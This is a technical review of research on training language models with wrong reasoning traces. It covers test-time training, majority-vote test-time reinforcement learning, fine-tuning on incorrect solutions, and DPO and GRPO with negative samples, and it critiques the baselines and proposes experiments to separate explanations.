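Training eight separate adapters, each on one trace, tests whether the traces need to interact, because the model cannot combine steps from different traces before it writes an answer. Accuracy falls by 10.3 points, or roughly 15 questions. This drop would be expected if joint training works like a vote on individual steps. It could also occur because the outer loop trained the model on groups of traces, so a single trace is unfamiliar and the four-step update suits it less well.

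Two further experiments remove one loop at a time. The averages below cover the same four benchmarks, again with all-wrong sets:

| Training | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions, answering without traces | 3.0% | 7.9% |
| The same fine-tuned model with eight wrong traces in its prompt | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Inner loop only, starting from an untrained adapter | 4.9% | 10.0% |
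| Both loops | 21.3% | 39.7% |

A model therefore has to learn how to benefit from wrong traces before training on them is useful. Access to solutions from frontier models does not explain the gain either, since the fine-tuned models learned from the same kind of solutions. A closer comparison is a model that learned to read traces in its prompt, using the same problems, traces and target solutions as TTT-Consolidate. It averaged 3.2% over all ten benchmarks with 1.7 billion parameters and 7.7% with 4 billion.

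### Weak baselines

Those scores are suspiciously low. GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing gets 25%, but the larger fine-tuned aggregator scored 3.5% on its minority sets. Voting over the same traces scored 16.2%. Picking one of the supplied answers at random would probably have scored much higher than 3.5%, so the training may have damaged the model or its answer format.

The no-update condition has a similar problem, since it is probably a poor substitute for solving the problem afresh. This is an inference from how the model was trained and prompted. The outer loss measures only how well the adapter works after the inner loop has changed it, so training doesn't reward the starting adapter for working unchanged. The prompt also still refers to memorised records that don't exist. On GPQA, the smaller model scored 6.6% before the update and 22.7% after it, but this 16-point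 gain is less impressive when compared with the original model's score.

The developers of these models published suitable scores in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025):

| Method | AIME 2025, 1.7B | AIME 2025, 4B | GPQA, 1.7B | GPQA, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, problem alone, no thinking | 9.8% | 19.1% | 28.6% | 41.7% |
| TTT-Consolidate, eight wrong traces | 36.6% | 69.5% | 22.7% | 22.5% |
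| Original model, problem alone, thinking mode | 36.8% | 65.6% | 40.1% | 55.9% |

The comparison is approximate because the Qwen team sampled tokens and allowed longer answers, whereas Wu and colleagues always took the most likely token. Still, both teams got similar thinking-mode scores, so the settings probably don't matter much.

The whole procedure left both models worse on GPQA than they were originally. The 16-point gain from the update only partly repaired damage from the earlier training or from the wrong traces. On AIME 2025, the gain was real and very large. Both models did about as well without hidden reasoning as they normally do in thinking mode.

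The AIME 2025 result did not carry over to AIME 2026, where the larger model scored 39.1% with TTT-Consolidate and 68.3% in thinking mode. TTT-Consolidate's 30-point drop from 2025 to 2026 is odd, because thinking mode scored about the same in both years. Each year has only 30 problems, so some of the drop could be chance.

Thinking mode is the closest comparison in these results to a strong fresh solve, and it beats the updated model on most benchmarks. The traces may still be useful, though. The model wrote up to 16,384 tokens in thinking mode and at most 8,192 after the update, and the wrong traces may replace some of the long reasoning it would otherwise need. To test whether the traces add anything beyond longer thinking, one could give the updated model the same thinking mode and token limit and see whether it beats the original model.

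It is also unclear whether the model benefits from its own failed reasoning or from that of stronger models. On average, about one trace in each set of eight came from Qwen3-30B-A3B or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and even a failed solution by a stronger model can contain steps that the answering model would not find. None of the controls separates these two effects. That would require sets written entirely by the answering model.

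### Using the reasoning or distrusting the answers

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model merely counts final answers. They took sets in which four to seven of the eight traces were correct and swapped the correct and incorrect final answers, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Most traces then had sound reasoning but a wrong final answer. Accuracy fell by up to 64 points for an aggregator trained with reinforcement learning, by up to 52 points for an untrained one, and by 5 to 17 points for TTT-Consolidate.

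The researchers conclude that the model uses the reasoning in the traces. The result rules out simple vote counting, but the small loss from swapping the answers could have another cause. Most training groups contained mainly wrong traces, so the outer loop may have trained the model to discount any answer stated in a trace. Such a model would barely react to swapped answers, however well or badly it used the reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but one could retrain the system on groups of mostly correct traces and repeat the swap.

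Distrust of the wrong solutions would help most on multiple-choice questions, because it could lead to the correct answer by elimination. The models above show no sign of this on GPQA. In the version with reinforcement learning, the outer loop first trains on frontier solutions as before, then rewards the model for correct answers it writes after the update. This hardly changed the score on the four mathematics benchmarks (22.0% instead of 21.3%), but it raised the smaller model's GPQA score from 22.7% to 40.0%, about the same as its score in thinking mode.

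Some of this increase was already there before the update, when the score was 19.7% instead of 6.6%. The update added another 20 points, which could come from better use of scientific reasoning or from eliminating the options chosen in the traces. Hiding the final answers and any mention of the chosen option from the traces could distinguish the two explanations, because elimination would stop working while help from the reasoning should remain.

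Three frontier models judged 100 of the smaller model's solutions to questions with all-wrong sets. Each judge saw the problem, the eight traces and the solution. By majority vote, they labelled 98 as synthesis, meaning the model had derived improved reasoning from the wrong traces. In a separate check of 100 solutions from minority sets, they found one near-verbatim copy of a trace.

The audit is good evidence against copying but weak evidence of recombination. The judges chose between synthesis and word-for-word copying of one trace, so they would probably have labeled a solution that used nothing from the traces as synthesis too. The figure of 98 is also hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy of about 24% on these questions, since a random sample of 100 solutions should contain about 76 wrong answers. Either the sample consisted mostly of correct solutions, or the judges saw "improved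 reasoning" in many incorrect ones. A simple control would be to mix in solutions the model wrote without traces and count how many the judges call synthesis.

### Training on failures with a reward or feedback

Other methods also train on a problem before answering it, but replace the learned update with some signal about which attempts are good. Test-time reinforcement learning takes that signal from a vote. The model answers each question many times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. If $a_k$ is the answer of trace $k$, this stand-in for the reference answer is

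$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = a],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A trace earns a reward of 1 if its answer equals $\hat{a}$. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority.

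On an all-wrong set, $\hat{a}$ is always wrong, so training rewards a mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each update makes the false answer more common, which gives it a larger share of the next vote. The same paper found that wrong majorities are much more frequent on harder questions. If the vote is close, the label can depend on which traces the model happened to draw, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

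Grading against the true answer avoids false rewards, but it gives the model no training signal when every attempt is wrong. Feedback on what went wrong still helps. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model repeatedly attempts one programming question and receives error messages from the tests. Given those messages, the same model predicts, token by token, what it would have written if it had had them from the start. Training shifts its weights towards these improved predictions, and the model tries again without the messages in its prompt.

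The experiment covered nine questions on which Qwen3-8B almost always failed, even with 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, the method found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the prompt. The sample is very small and includes only questions that at least one of the three methods solved. On one question, only the trained model found a solution, first doing so after 321 attempts.

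On 78% of the hard questions, the initial model never succeeded when it read the feedback on a single failed attempt and tried again. The many small updates therefore achieved something that reading the feedback once could not.

The error messages seem to have been more useful than the failed programs. In a related training experiment, the model reached 48.3% accuracy when it learned from the test output and, where available, one of its own successful solutions. Accuracy dropped to 44.5% when the prompt also included the failed attempt. The model's retries also gave the same test output as before 30.0% of the time when the prompt included the attempt, compared with 10.1% when it didn't. The pattern was the same in prompting, where a model that saw only the past feedback did significantly better on the hard questions than one that also saw its past attempts.

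## Fine-tuning a model on wrong solutions

Lasting fine-tuning is tested on new problems, so wrong traces help only if they teach the model something that carries over.

### The standard experiment

Most studies follow the same four steps:

1. A teacher model writes several traces for each of a few thousand problems.
2. A program splits the traces by final answer.
3. Two identical copies of a student model train with SFT under the same settings, one on the correct traces and one on the wrong ones.
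4. Both copies, and the untrained student, answer new problems.

Yu and colleagues ran this experiment on their 48,000 traces, 22,222 correct and 25,778 wrong. The teacher was Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off. Four students each trained for three passes on either the correct or the wrong traces. The table gives their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives $R$, the share of the gain retained.

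| Student | Untrained | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

The overall figures given earlier, 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the gain, are averages over these runs and a second set with a different loss. Llama did worse, losing about a fifth of the gain.

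The second loss replaces $-\log p$ with $-p$ for each token, where $p$ is the probability the student assigns to it. This puts much less weight on unlikely tokens. With this loss, Llama retained 95% of the gain, perhaps because errors are often unlikely tokens. The other students show no such pattern, though, so Llama's result may be due to chance.

The result also holds for other training data. Yu and colleagues tried a teacher from another model family, traces written in thinking mode, and science questions instead of mathematics. On the mathematics benchmarks, models trained on wrong traces never scored more than 2.1 points below those trained on correct ones.

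Students improved even on the problems in their training set. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of these before training, 36.4% after training on correct traces and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its score would have fallen. Traces in this dataset average 1,337 tokens, and the final answer takes up only a few of them, so the answer has little influence on the loss.

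Much of the improvement came from problems that the student models could already solve occasionally. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was right in 6.9% of its attempts, but it solved 50.5% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Fine-tuning on wrong traces raised these figures to 25.9% and 56.1%. Some of the gain may come simply from learning to finish a solution and put the answer in a box.

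### Differences in difficulty and size

Splitting traces by final answer also splits them by difficulty. If the teacher solves a problem in 15 of 16 attempts, that problem adds 15 traces to the correct set and one to the wrong set. A problem it never solves adds all 16 to the wrong set. The wrong set is also 16% larger, so the student trained on it gets about 604 weight updates instead of 521.

Problem difficulty seems to matter less than one might expect. In another test, Yu and colleagues trained each of two larger students only on problems it already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 problems for one and 643 for the other. Both improved about as much as when they trained on 3,000 random problems. This makes it less likely that harder problems gave the wrong traces a hidden advantage, though it doesn't rule that out.

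A cleaner design uses one correct and one wrong trace for each problem. *Shape of Thought* came close to this, since most of its wrong traces came from problems that the teacher had also solved. On 500 MATH problems, the student Gemma-2-2B scored 12% untrained, 23% after training on correct traces and 19% after training on wrong ones. Wrong traces therefore produced 64% of the gain that correct traces did, a much smaller share than for most of Yu and colleagues' student models. Better matching may not explain this difference, because the models differ too. The study also reports the best test score reached during training, which inflates the results for both kinds of trace.

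### A lead outside mathematics

Tian and colleagues found that wrong traces can do better than correct ones on subjects outside the training data. They trained students on about 3,600 mathematics traces of each kind, for 20 passes. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training traces | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
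| Correct | 53.5% | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Wrong | 53.5% | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Both (twice as many) | 52.7% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

All five students scored 10 to 15 points higher on general reasoning when trained on wrong traces than when trained on correct ones. The advantage was much smaller when the traces came from MMLU. Students trained on wrong MMLU traces scored an average of 2.0 points higher in mathematics but 2.4 points lower on general reasoning, which was now their training subject.

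The MMLU results are more trustworthy because most of those wrong traces contain real errors, whereas about seven in ten of the "wrong" mathematics traces may be correct. Mislabelling alone cannot explain a 15-point lead, because if the wrong traces were just like the correct ones, the two students should score the same. The two sets must differ in some other way that affects performance outside mathematics.

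One possible explanation for the gaps is the form of the answer. The largest gap, 21 points, was on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned the same student on correct mathematics traces from Qwen3-14B, it scored 1.1% on the test, though guessing would give about 10%. The student was probably not giving its choice in a form that the scoring program could read. Correct mathematics traces all end in an answer that the checker can parse, often a number, and a student may learn to end every solution that way. The "wrong" set includes answers that the checker misread, so the answers in it probably vary more in form. Counting the responses with no readable option would test this explanation.

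### Weighting traces by how fast the student learns them

Tian and colleagues also propose a training method, gain-based loss weighting (GLOW), that uses all the traces without checking their answers. After each pass $t$ through the data, a program records how much the loss on trace $i$ has fallen:

$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \ell_i^{(t-1)} - \ell_i^{(t)}.$$

Here $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is the loss on trace $i$ in pass $t$. The program then multiplies the loss on that trace by a weight

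$$w_i^{(t)} = \alpha\left(1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta_i^{(t)})\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the developer chooses. Every weight is 1 in the first pass. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 12$, a trace gets a weight of 0.5 if its loss has not changed, 0.23 if its loss has fallen by 0.1, and 0.77 if its loss has risen by 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the traces that the student is learning most slowly. Early in training, these tend to be the wrong ones.

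Compared with ordinary training on all the traces, GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 2.5 points in mathematics, 1.7 on general reasoning and 0.7 on planning and medicine. These gains are small for an evaluation with one response per question. Half of the mathematics gain comes from two more correct answers on a 40-question test. Another weakness is that GLOW raises a trace's weight when its loss stops falling, whether because the student has already learned the trace or because it contains unpredictable errors.

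### Fifty traces

A student needs very few traces to show the effect. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 50 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. They tested it on 256 problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions:

| Training data | Single attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
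| 50 wrong traces from QwQ | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| 50 correct traces from QwQ | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| 4,953 correct traces from a model without reasoning training | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| 50 correct solutions written by people | 3.9–5.5% | 10.9–15.2% |
| None, with 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | 5.4% | 13.3% |

The two-point lead for wrong traces is probably noise. Models fine-tuned on other sets of 50 correct traces, of similar length but from easier, harder or fewer problems, scored between 19.4% and 21.2%. Some of the wrong traces may also be correct. One training problem is to find all whole-number solutions of $x^2 + 2y^2 = z^2$, and the reference answer is a formula with three parameters. Answers to such a problem can take many forms, so a program could easily reject a correct one.

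The source of the traces mattered far more than their correctness. Experienced competition solvers wrote the human solutions and revised them through four versions, adding false starts and headings such as "But wait...", yet these solutions barely helped the student model. Du and colleagues suspect that the mixture of writing styles partly explains this.

*Shape of Thought* has more direct evidence that style matters. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on human solutions to the MATH problems, two points lower than after training on wrong traces. When a larger Gemma model paraphrased the human solutions, the score rose to 20%. The fact that wrong traces beat human solutions is therefore weak evidence that errors don't matter, because the human text is also less familiar to the student.

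### Earlier results

The idea that models can learn from wrong answers predates these studies. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who from their statements. A program generates and solves the puzzles, so there are no grading errors.

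The models were trained on answers without any reasoning. Each wrong answer switched the roles of a random number of characters, at least one. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, did not improve after training on wrong answers to five-character puzzles, and it got worse at smaller puzzles.

Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama may have learned from the roles that remained correct. But in a five-character puzzle, their method makes three roles wrong on average, so the answers were worse than random guesses. Llama may instead have learned mainly to name a role for every character in the required format, which GPT-4o-mini could perhaps already do.

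In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini learned from step-by-step solutions with correct final answers. Replacing one step with a step from another puzzle slowed learning and lowered accuracy, but shuffling the steps did more harm.

A few months later, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found the same thing with long mathematics traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ, on about as many wrong ones, and on damaged copies of the correct ones. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

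| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong | 63.1% |
| Correct, with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Correct, with all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Correct, with all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |

The paper reports an average score of 56.7% for the untrained student, but the four scores used to calculate it average 54.2%. Based on the corrected average, the student retained 73% of the gain when trained on wrong traces and 16% when trained on shuffled ones.

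Accuracy barely drops when the program replaces 70% of digits with random ones from 0 to 9, but it collapses when the program replaces all of them. The difference probably comes from how often the correct digit still appears. At 70%, it appears 37% of the time (30% left alone, plus a tenth of the other 70%), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so the student can still learn that the correct digit is the most likely one. At 100%, all ten digits are equally common, and the student learns to write numbers at random.

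So random errors largely cancel out, as the different mistakes did in the three traces for the counting problem, but a mistake the teacher makes repeatedly would not cancel out.

### Where correctness mattered

Some tests show a large advantage for correct traces. The clearest is in *Shape of Thought*, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Before training, all three students scored 0% with no examples in the prompt. They reached 34% to 38% after training on correct traces, but only 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones.

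A program can grade Countdown exactly by evaluating the expression. Knights-and-knaves puzzles, where training on wrong answers did not help GPT-4o-mini, can also be graded exactly. Grading errors may therefore have made wrong traces look better in other studies. But these puzzles also leave little room for error. A wrong Countdown trace ends with an expression that misses the target, so a student model that imitates it learns to stop too early.

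When Tian and colleagues trained on MMLU and tested on the similar but harder MMLU-Pro, correct traces also gave higher scores than incorrect ones, by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 10 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. In the code-generation tests in *Shape of Thought*, training on correct programs gave scores 2 to 6 points higher than training on wrong ones. So filtering for correctness can help, especially when the test resembles the training data and the labels are reliable.

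### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the student learns a way of working, such as splitting a problem into parts and continuing a derivation over many steps. Yu and colleagues favour this view. They illustrate it with the product

$$\frac{8}{4} \cdot \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{16}{12} \cdots \frac{2008}{2004},$$

in which almost everything cancels to leave 502. A wrong trace starts at the second factor and runs one factor too far, getting 503/2. It still recognises the pattern, writes out the factors and cancels them.

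This explanation fits the gains from only 50 traces and from problems the student could already solve. It also fits the shuffling experiment, because shuffling keeps most of the correct statements but destroys the order of the work.

A familiar format is not enough, however, because the student needs at least some sound reasoning to imitate. *Shape of Thought* had the teacher write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B predicted these about as well as normal traces, but training on them lowered its MATH score from 12% to 8%.

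Perhaps the model learns from the correct steps. The cancelling trace above cannot separate this explanation from the previous one, because it contains both good habits and valid steps. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) test this most directly in *Stepwise-Querying*, a paper on getting detailed solutions from a teacher model one step at a time. They added wrong traces to a set of correct ones and tested four student models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.5 points when the wrong traces had many valid steps, and fell for every student when they had few.

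Extra training data cannot explain why one addition helped and the other hurt. But traces with few valid steps are probably also less coherent, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of valid steps. The shuffling result suggests that valid steps help mainly when they follow from one another.

Tian and colleagues favour a third explanation, that errors vary more than correct solutions and this variety prevents overfitting, in which a student learns quirks of its training data that don't carry over to other data. They found that the loss fell more slowly on wrong traces and that the resulting student's next-token predictions were less certain during reasoning. However, wrong traces come from harder problems on average, and a teacher's reasoning may also be more hesitant on those.

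The students' scores during training don't look like ordinary overfitting. Overfitting to correct mathematics should have lowered a student's scores in other subjects as training went on. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.8% before training and 61.0% after both five and twenty passes through the correct traces. With wrong traces, it scored 62.6% after five passes and 73.1% after twenty. The student trained on correct traces kept its gain, but those traces seem to have taught it less that was useful in other subjects.

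Hou and colleagues improved their student's general reasoning by adding about 98,000 wrong traces to 39,000 correct ones. A language model labelled the solution methods in their traces and found 138, many rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and students trained on them used those methods more often. But this is evidence for variety in methods, not in errors, and another 98,000 correct traces might have worked as well.

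Variety in the problems seems to matter little. With a roughly fixed number of attempts, Yu and colleagues got almost the same results from 500 problems as from 16,000.

The last explanation is that many traces labeled wrong are actually correct. This can make training on "wrong" traces work as well as training on right ones, and it probably explains much of the tie that Tian and colleagues found in mathematics. It is less clear how much it explains the main experiment of Yu and colleagues. If their checker missed one correct answer in ten, about 2,500 of the 25,778 traces labeled wrong would be correct.

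Even ten percent mislabelled traces could matter, because students learn a lot from few examples. With longer training, 512 correct traces alone brought Qwen3-1.7B-Base to 20.4%, compared with 26.5% for all 22,222. A few thousand mislabelled traces could therefore produce much of the gain if the truly wrong ones did little damage. The deliberately flawed solutions did a lot of damage, even when a quarter of the training set was correct, so the ordinary wrong traces must have been much better. Yu and colleagues say that many of the ordinary wrong traces were nearly correct, and that their conclusion applies mainly to small, local errors.

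### Experiments that would separate the explanations

More than one of these explanations may be true. Each pair still makes different predictions for at least one experiment:

| Explanations | Experiment | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Way of working or correct steps | Keep the plan and checks in each trace, but make many steps false | A small loss favours the way of working; a large loss favours the steps |
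| Way of working or varied errors | Compare traces that all contain one kind of error with traces that contain many kinds | A tie favours the way of working; a lead for many kinds favours varied errors |
| Way of working or mislabelling | Replace mislabelled traces with truly wrong ones and train again | An unchanged gain favours the way of working; a lost gain favours mislabelling |
| Correct steps or varied errors | Correct the errors and leave the rest of each trace alone | Equal or better scores favour the steps; worse scores in other subjects favour varied errors |
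| Correct steps or mislabelling | Sort truly wrong traces by their share of valid steps | A gain that grows with this share favours the steps; no gain at any share favours mislabelling |
| Varied errors or mislabelling | Repeat the mathematics comparison of Tian and colleagues with hand-checked labels | A lead for wrong traces favours varied errors; a lead for correct ones favours mislabelling |

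Correcting the errors in wrong traces would keep the problem, the style and almost all of the text the same, so it would show how much the errors themselves harm the student's performance. Comparing separate correct and wrong traces cannot show this. The editor should change as little as possible, because a model that rewrites whole traces could also make them more familiar to the student. If a mistake comes early in the trace, the editor would have to update every later number that depends on it.

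## Using wrong solutions as examples of what to avoid

Fine-tuning on a wrong trace makes a model more likely to write every token in it. Training can instead make the trace less likely, and either method can improve a model.

The difference shows at a single token. Suppose a model is counting the one-digit numbers from 1 to 999. It gives probability 0.6 to "10", 0.3 to "9" and 0.1 to "8", draws "10", and the trace fails. The model computes these probabilities from scores called logits, one for each possible token, and training shifts the logits. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the direction of the shift. If the model drew token $y$, the logit $z_v$ of token $v$ changes in proportion to

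$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} R\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y,\\ -R\,\pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{if } v \neq y, \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_v$ is the probability of token $v$, and $R$ is +1 to reinforce the trace or −1 to penalise it. With $R = -1$, the logits of "10", "9" and "8" change by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. A step of that size moves the probabilities to about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. An equal step in the other direction, which imitates the trace, would raise "10" to 0.69.

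The penalty redistributes the lost probability among the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. It contains no information that "9" is right, so if the model had given 0.3 to "8" and 0.1 to "9", the wrong "8" would have gained more. The penalty also applies to every token of the trace, including those in valid steps, although it has little effect on near-certain tokens. At a probability of 0.99, the logit changes by only −0.0099.

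### Preference pairs and the step that went wrong

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs, each with a correct trace $y^+$ and a wrong trace $y^-$ for the same problem. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right].$$

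Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the correct trace relative to the wrong one. One update with step size $\eta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right].$$

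The first gradient is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct trace, and the second is fine-tuning on the wrong trace with the sign reversed. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 when $m$ reaches 3, so pairs that are already well separated contribute little to the update. The loss depends only on the gap between the traces, so it can fall even if both traces become less likely, as long as the wrong trace's likelihood falls further.

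Training on pairs of whole traces can work badly. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then sampled wrong traces from the fine-tuned models. Standard DPO on these traces did no better than the original fine-tuning, because it lowers the probability of good steps along with bad ones.

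Their remedy was to find the step that did the damage. From each step $i$ of a wrong trace, the model writes several continuations, which give an estimate of $Q_i$, the chance of still reaching the correct answer. The credit for a step is the change it causes:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

Trace B from the counting problem finds 9 one-digit numbers, then wrongly counts 72 two-digit numbers, then finds 648 three-digit numbers. If the model's chance of success is 60% at the start, 65% after the first count, and 5% after each of the other two, the three steps get credits of +0.05, −0.60 and 0. Setlur and colleagues cut each wrong trace just after the first step with the lowest $Q_i$ and use the shortened trace as $y^-$. Here the cut comes after the wrong count of 72, so training no longer penalises the valid count of 648.

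With this change, the models did as well as models fine-tuned on correct solutions to eight times as many problems, which is the result the paper is known for. Training on the models' own correct traces had already doubled the efficiency, so the wrong traces account for roughly another factor of four. The eightfold gain is in the number of problems, not computation, and each step of each wrong trace needs several extra continuations.

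Wrong solutions with plausible reasoning make better negative examples, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write them.

### Why eight failures cancel out

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a very common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, doesn't need pairs. The model writes $G$ traces for a problem, and each trace gets a weight based on its reward $r_i$:

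$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update above leaves out averaging over tokens and a cap on large changes.

When all eight traces in a group are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also 0, but programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Setting the reward for a wrong trace to −1 doesn't help, because the mean also becomes −1.

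With one correct trace, the mean is 0.125. The correct trace is 0.875 above it and each wrong trace is 0.125 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.331 gives weights of +2.65 and −0.38. In general, as Wang, Basu and colleagues show in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), the weights depend only on the numbers of correct and wrong traces, $n^+$ and $n^-$. They are $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ for a correct trace and $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$ for a wrong one:

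| Correct traces out of eight | Weight of each correct trace | Weight of each wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO penalises a failure most heavily on problems the model nearly always solves. On hard problems, the model learns mainly from its rare successes, and a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question gets the same large weight as a sound solution.

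All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. At 5% accuracy, a model fails all eight attempts 66% of the time ($0.95^8$), and at 1% accuracy 92% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to choose training problems, since at accuracies between 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups contain both correct and wrong traces. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early on and about 35% at the end, even with 16 traces per problem.

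Groups in which every trace is wrong can still affect training when developers reuse a batch for several updates, as they often do. By the later updates, the other problems have already changed the model, and these groups can pull it back towards its earlier state, which may stabilise training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing groups with identical rewards made GRPO substantially worse.

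Partial credit also breaks the tie, but it can reward mistakes. Suppose a judge gives seven wrong traces −0.9 and an eighth −0.4. The mean is about −0.84, so the eighth trace gets a positive weight and training makes it more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) identifies this problem and notes that it's common early in training, when most attempts fail.

### Training on penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from penalties alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with eight traces each, using only the wrong traces in one version and only the correct ones in another. Every wrong trace got a fixed weight of −1. They had to skip the usual step of subtracting the mean, which would have turned every weight into zero. A problem whose eight traces were all wrong therefore counted in full.

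The table shows the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt, and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct traces only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong traces only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
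| Both, correct traces at one tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalties alone produced 95% of GRPO's single-attempt gain on MATH. They also preserved the variety of the model's solutions, whereas training on correct traces alone lowered the score at 256 attempts by 5.7 points. The logit formula explains both results. Reinforcing a correct solution lowers the probability of every alternative, including other correct solutions, while penalising a wrong one spreads probability among the alternatives. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less convincing because a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

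Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates when they only penalized wrong traces, but not when they also included correct traces at one tenth weight. In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with that mixture and found that training could still collapse, with the number of fully solved questions falling sharply. In their comparison, the mixture still beat GRPO at 256 attempts on MATH (96.3% to 95.2%) but solved one fewer problem on AIME 2025. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that wrong traces help preserve variety, but that training on only correct or only wrong traces harms reasoning.

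A more serious limit appears on unfamiliar tasks. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compares mathematics with SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the models could hardly solve before training:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Correct and wrong traces | 71.0% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
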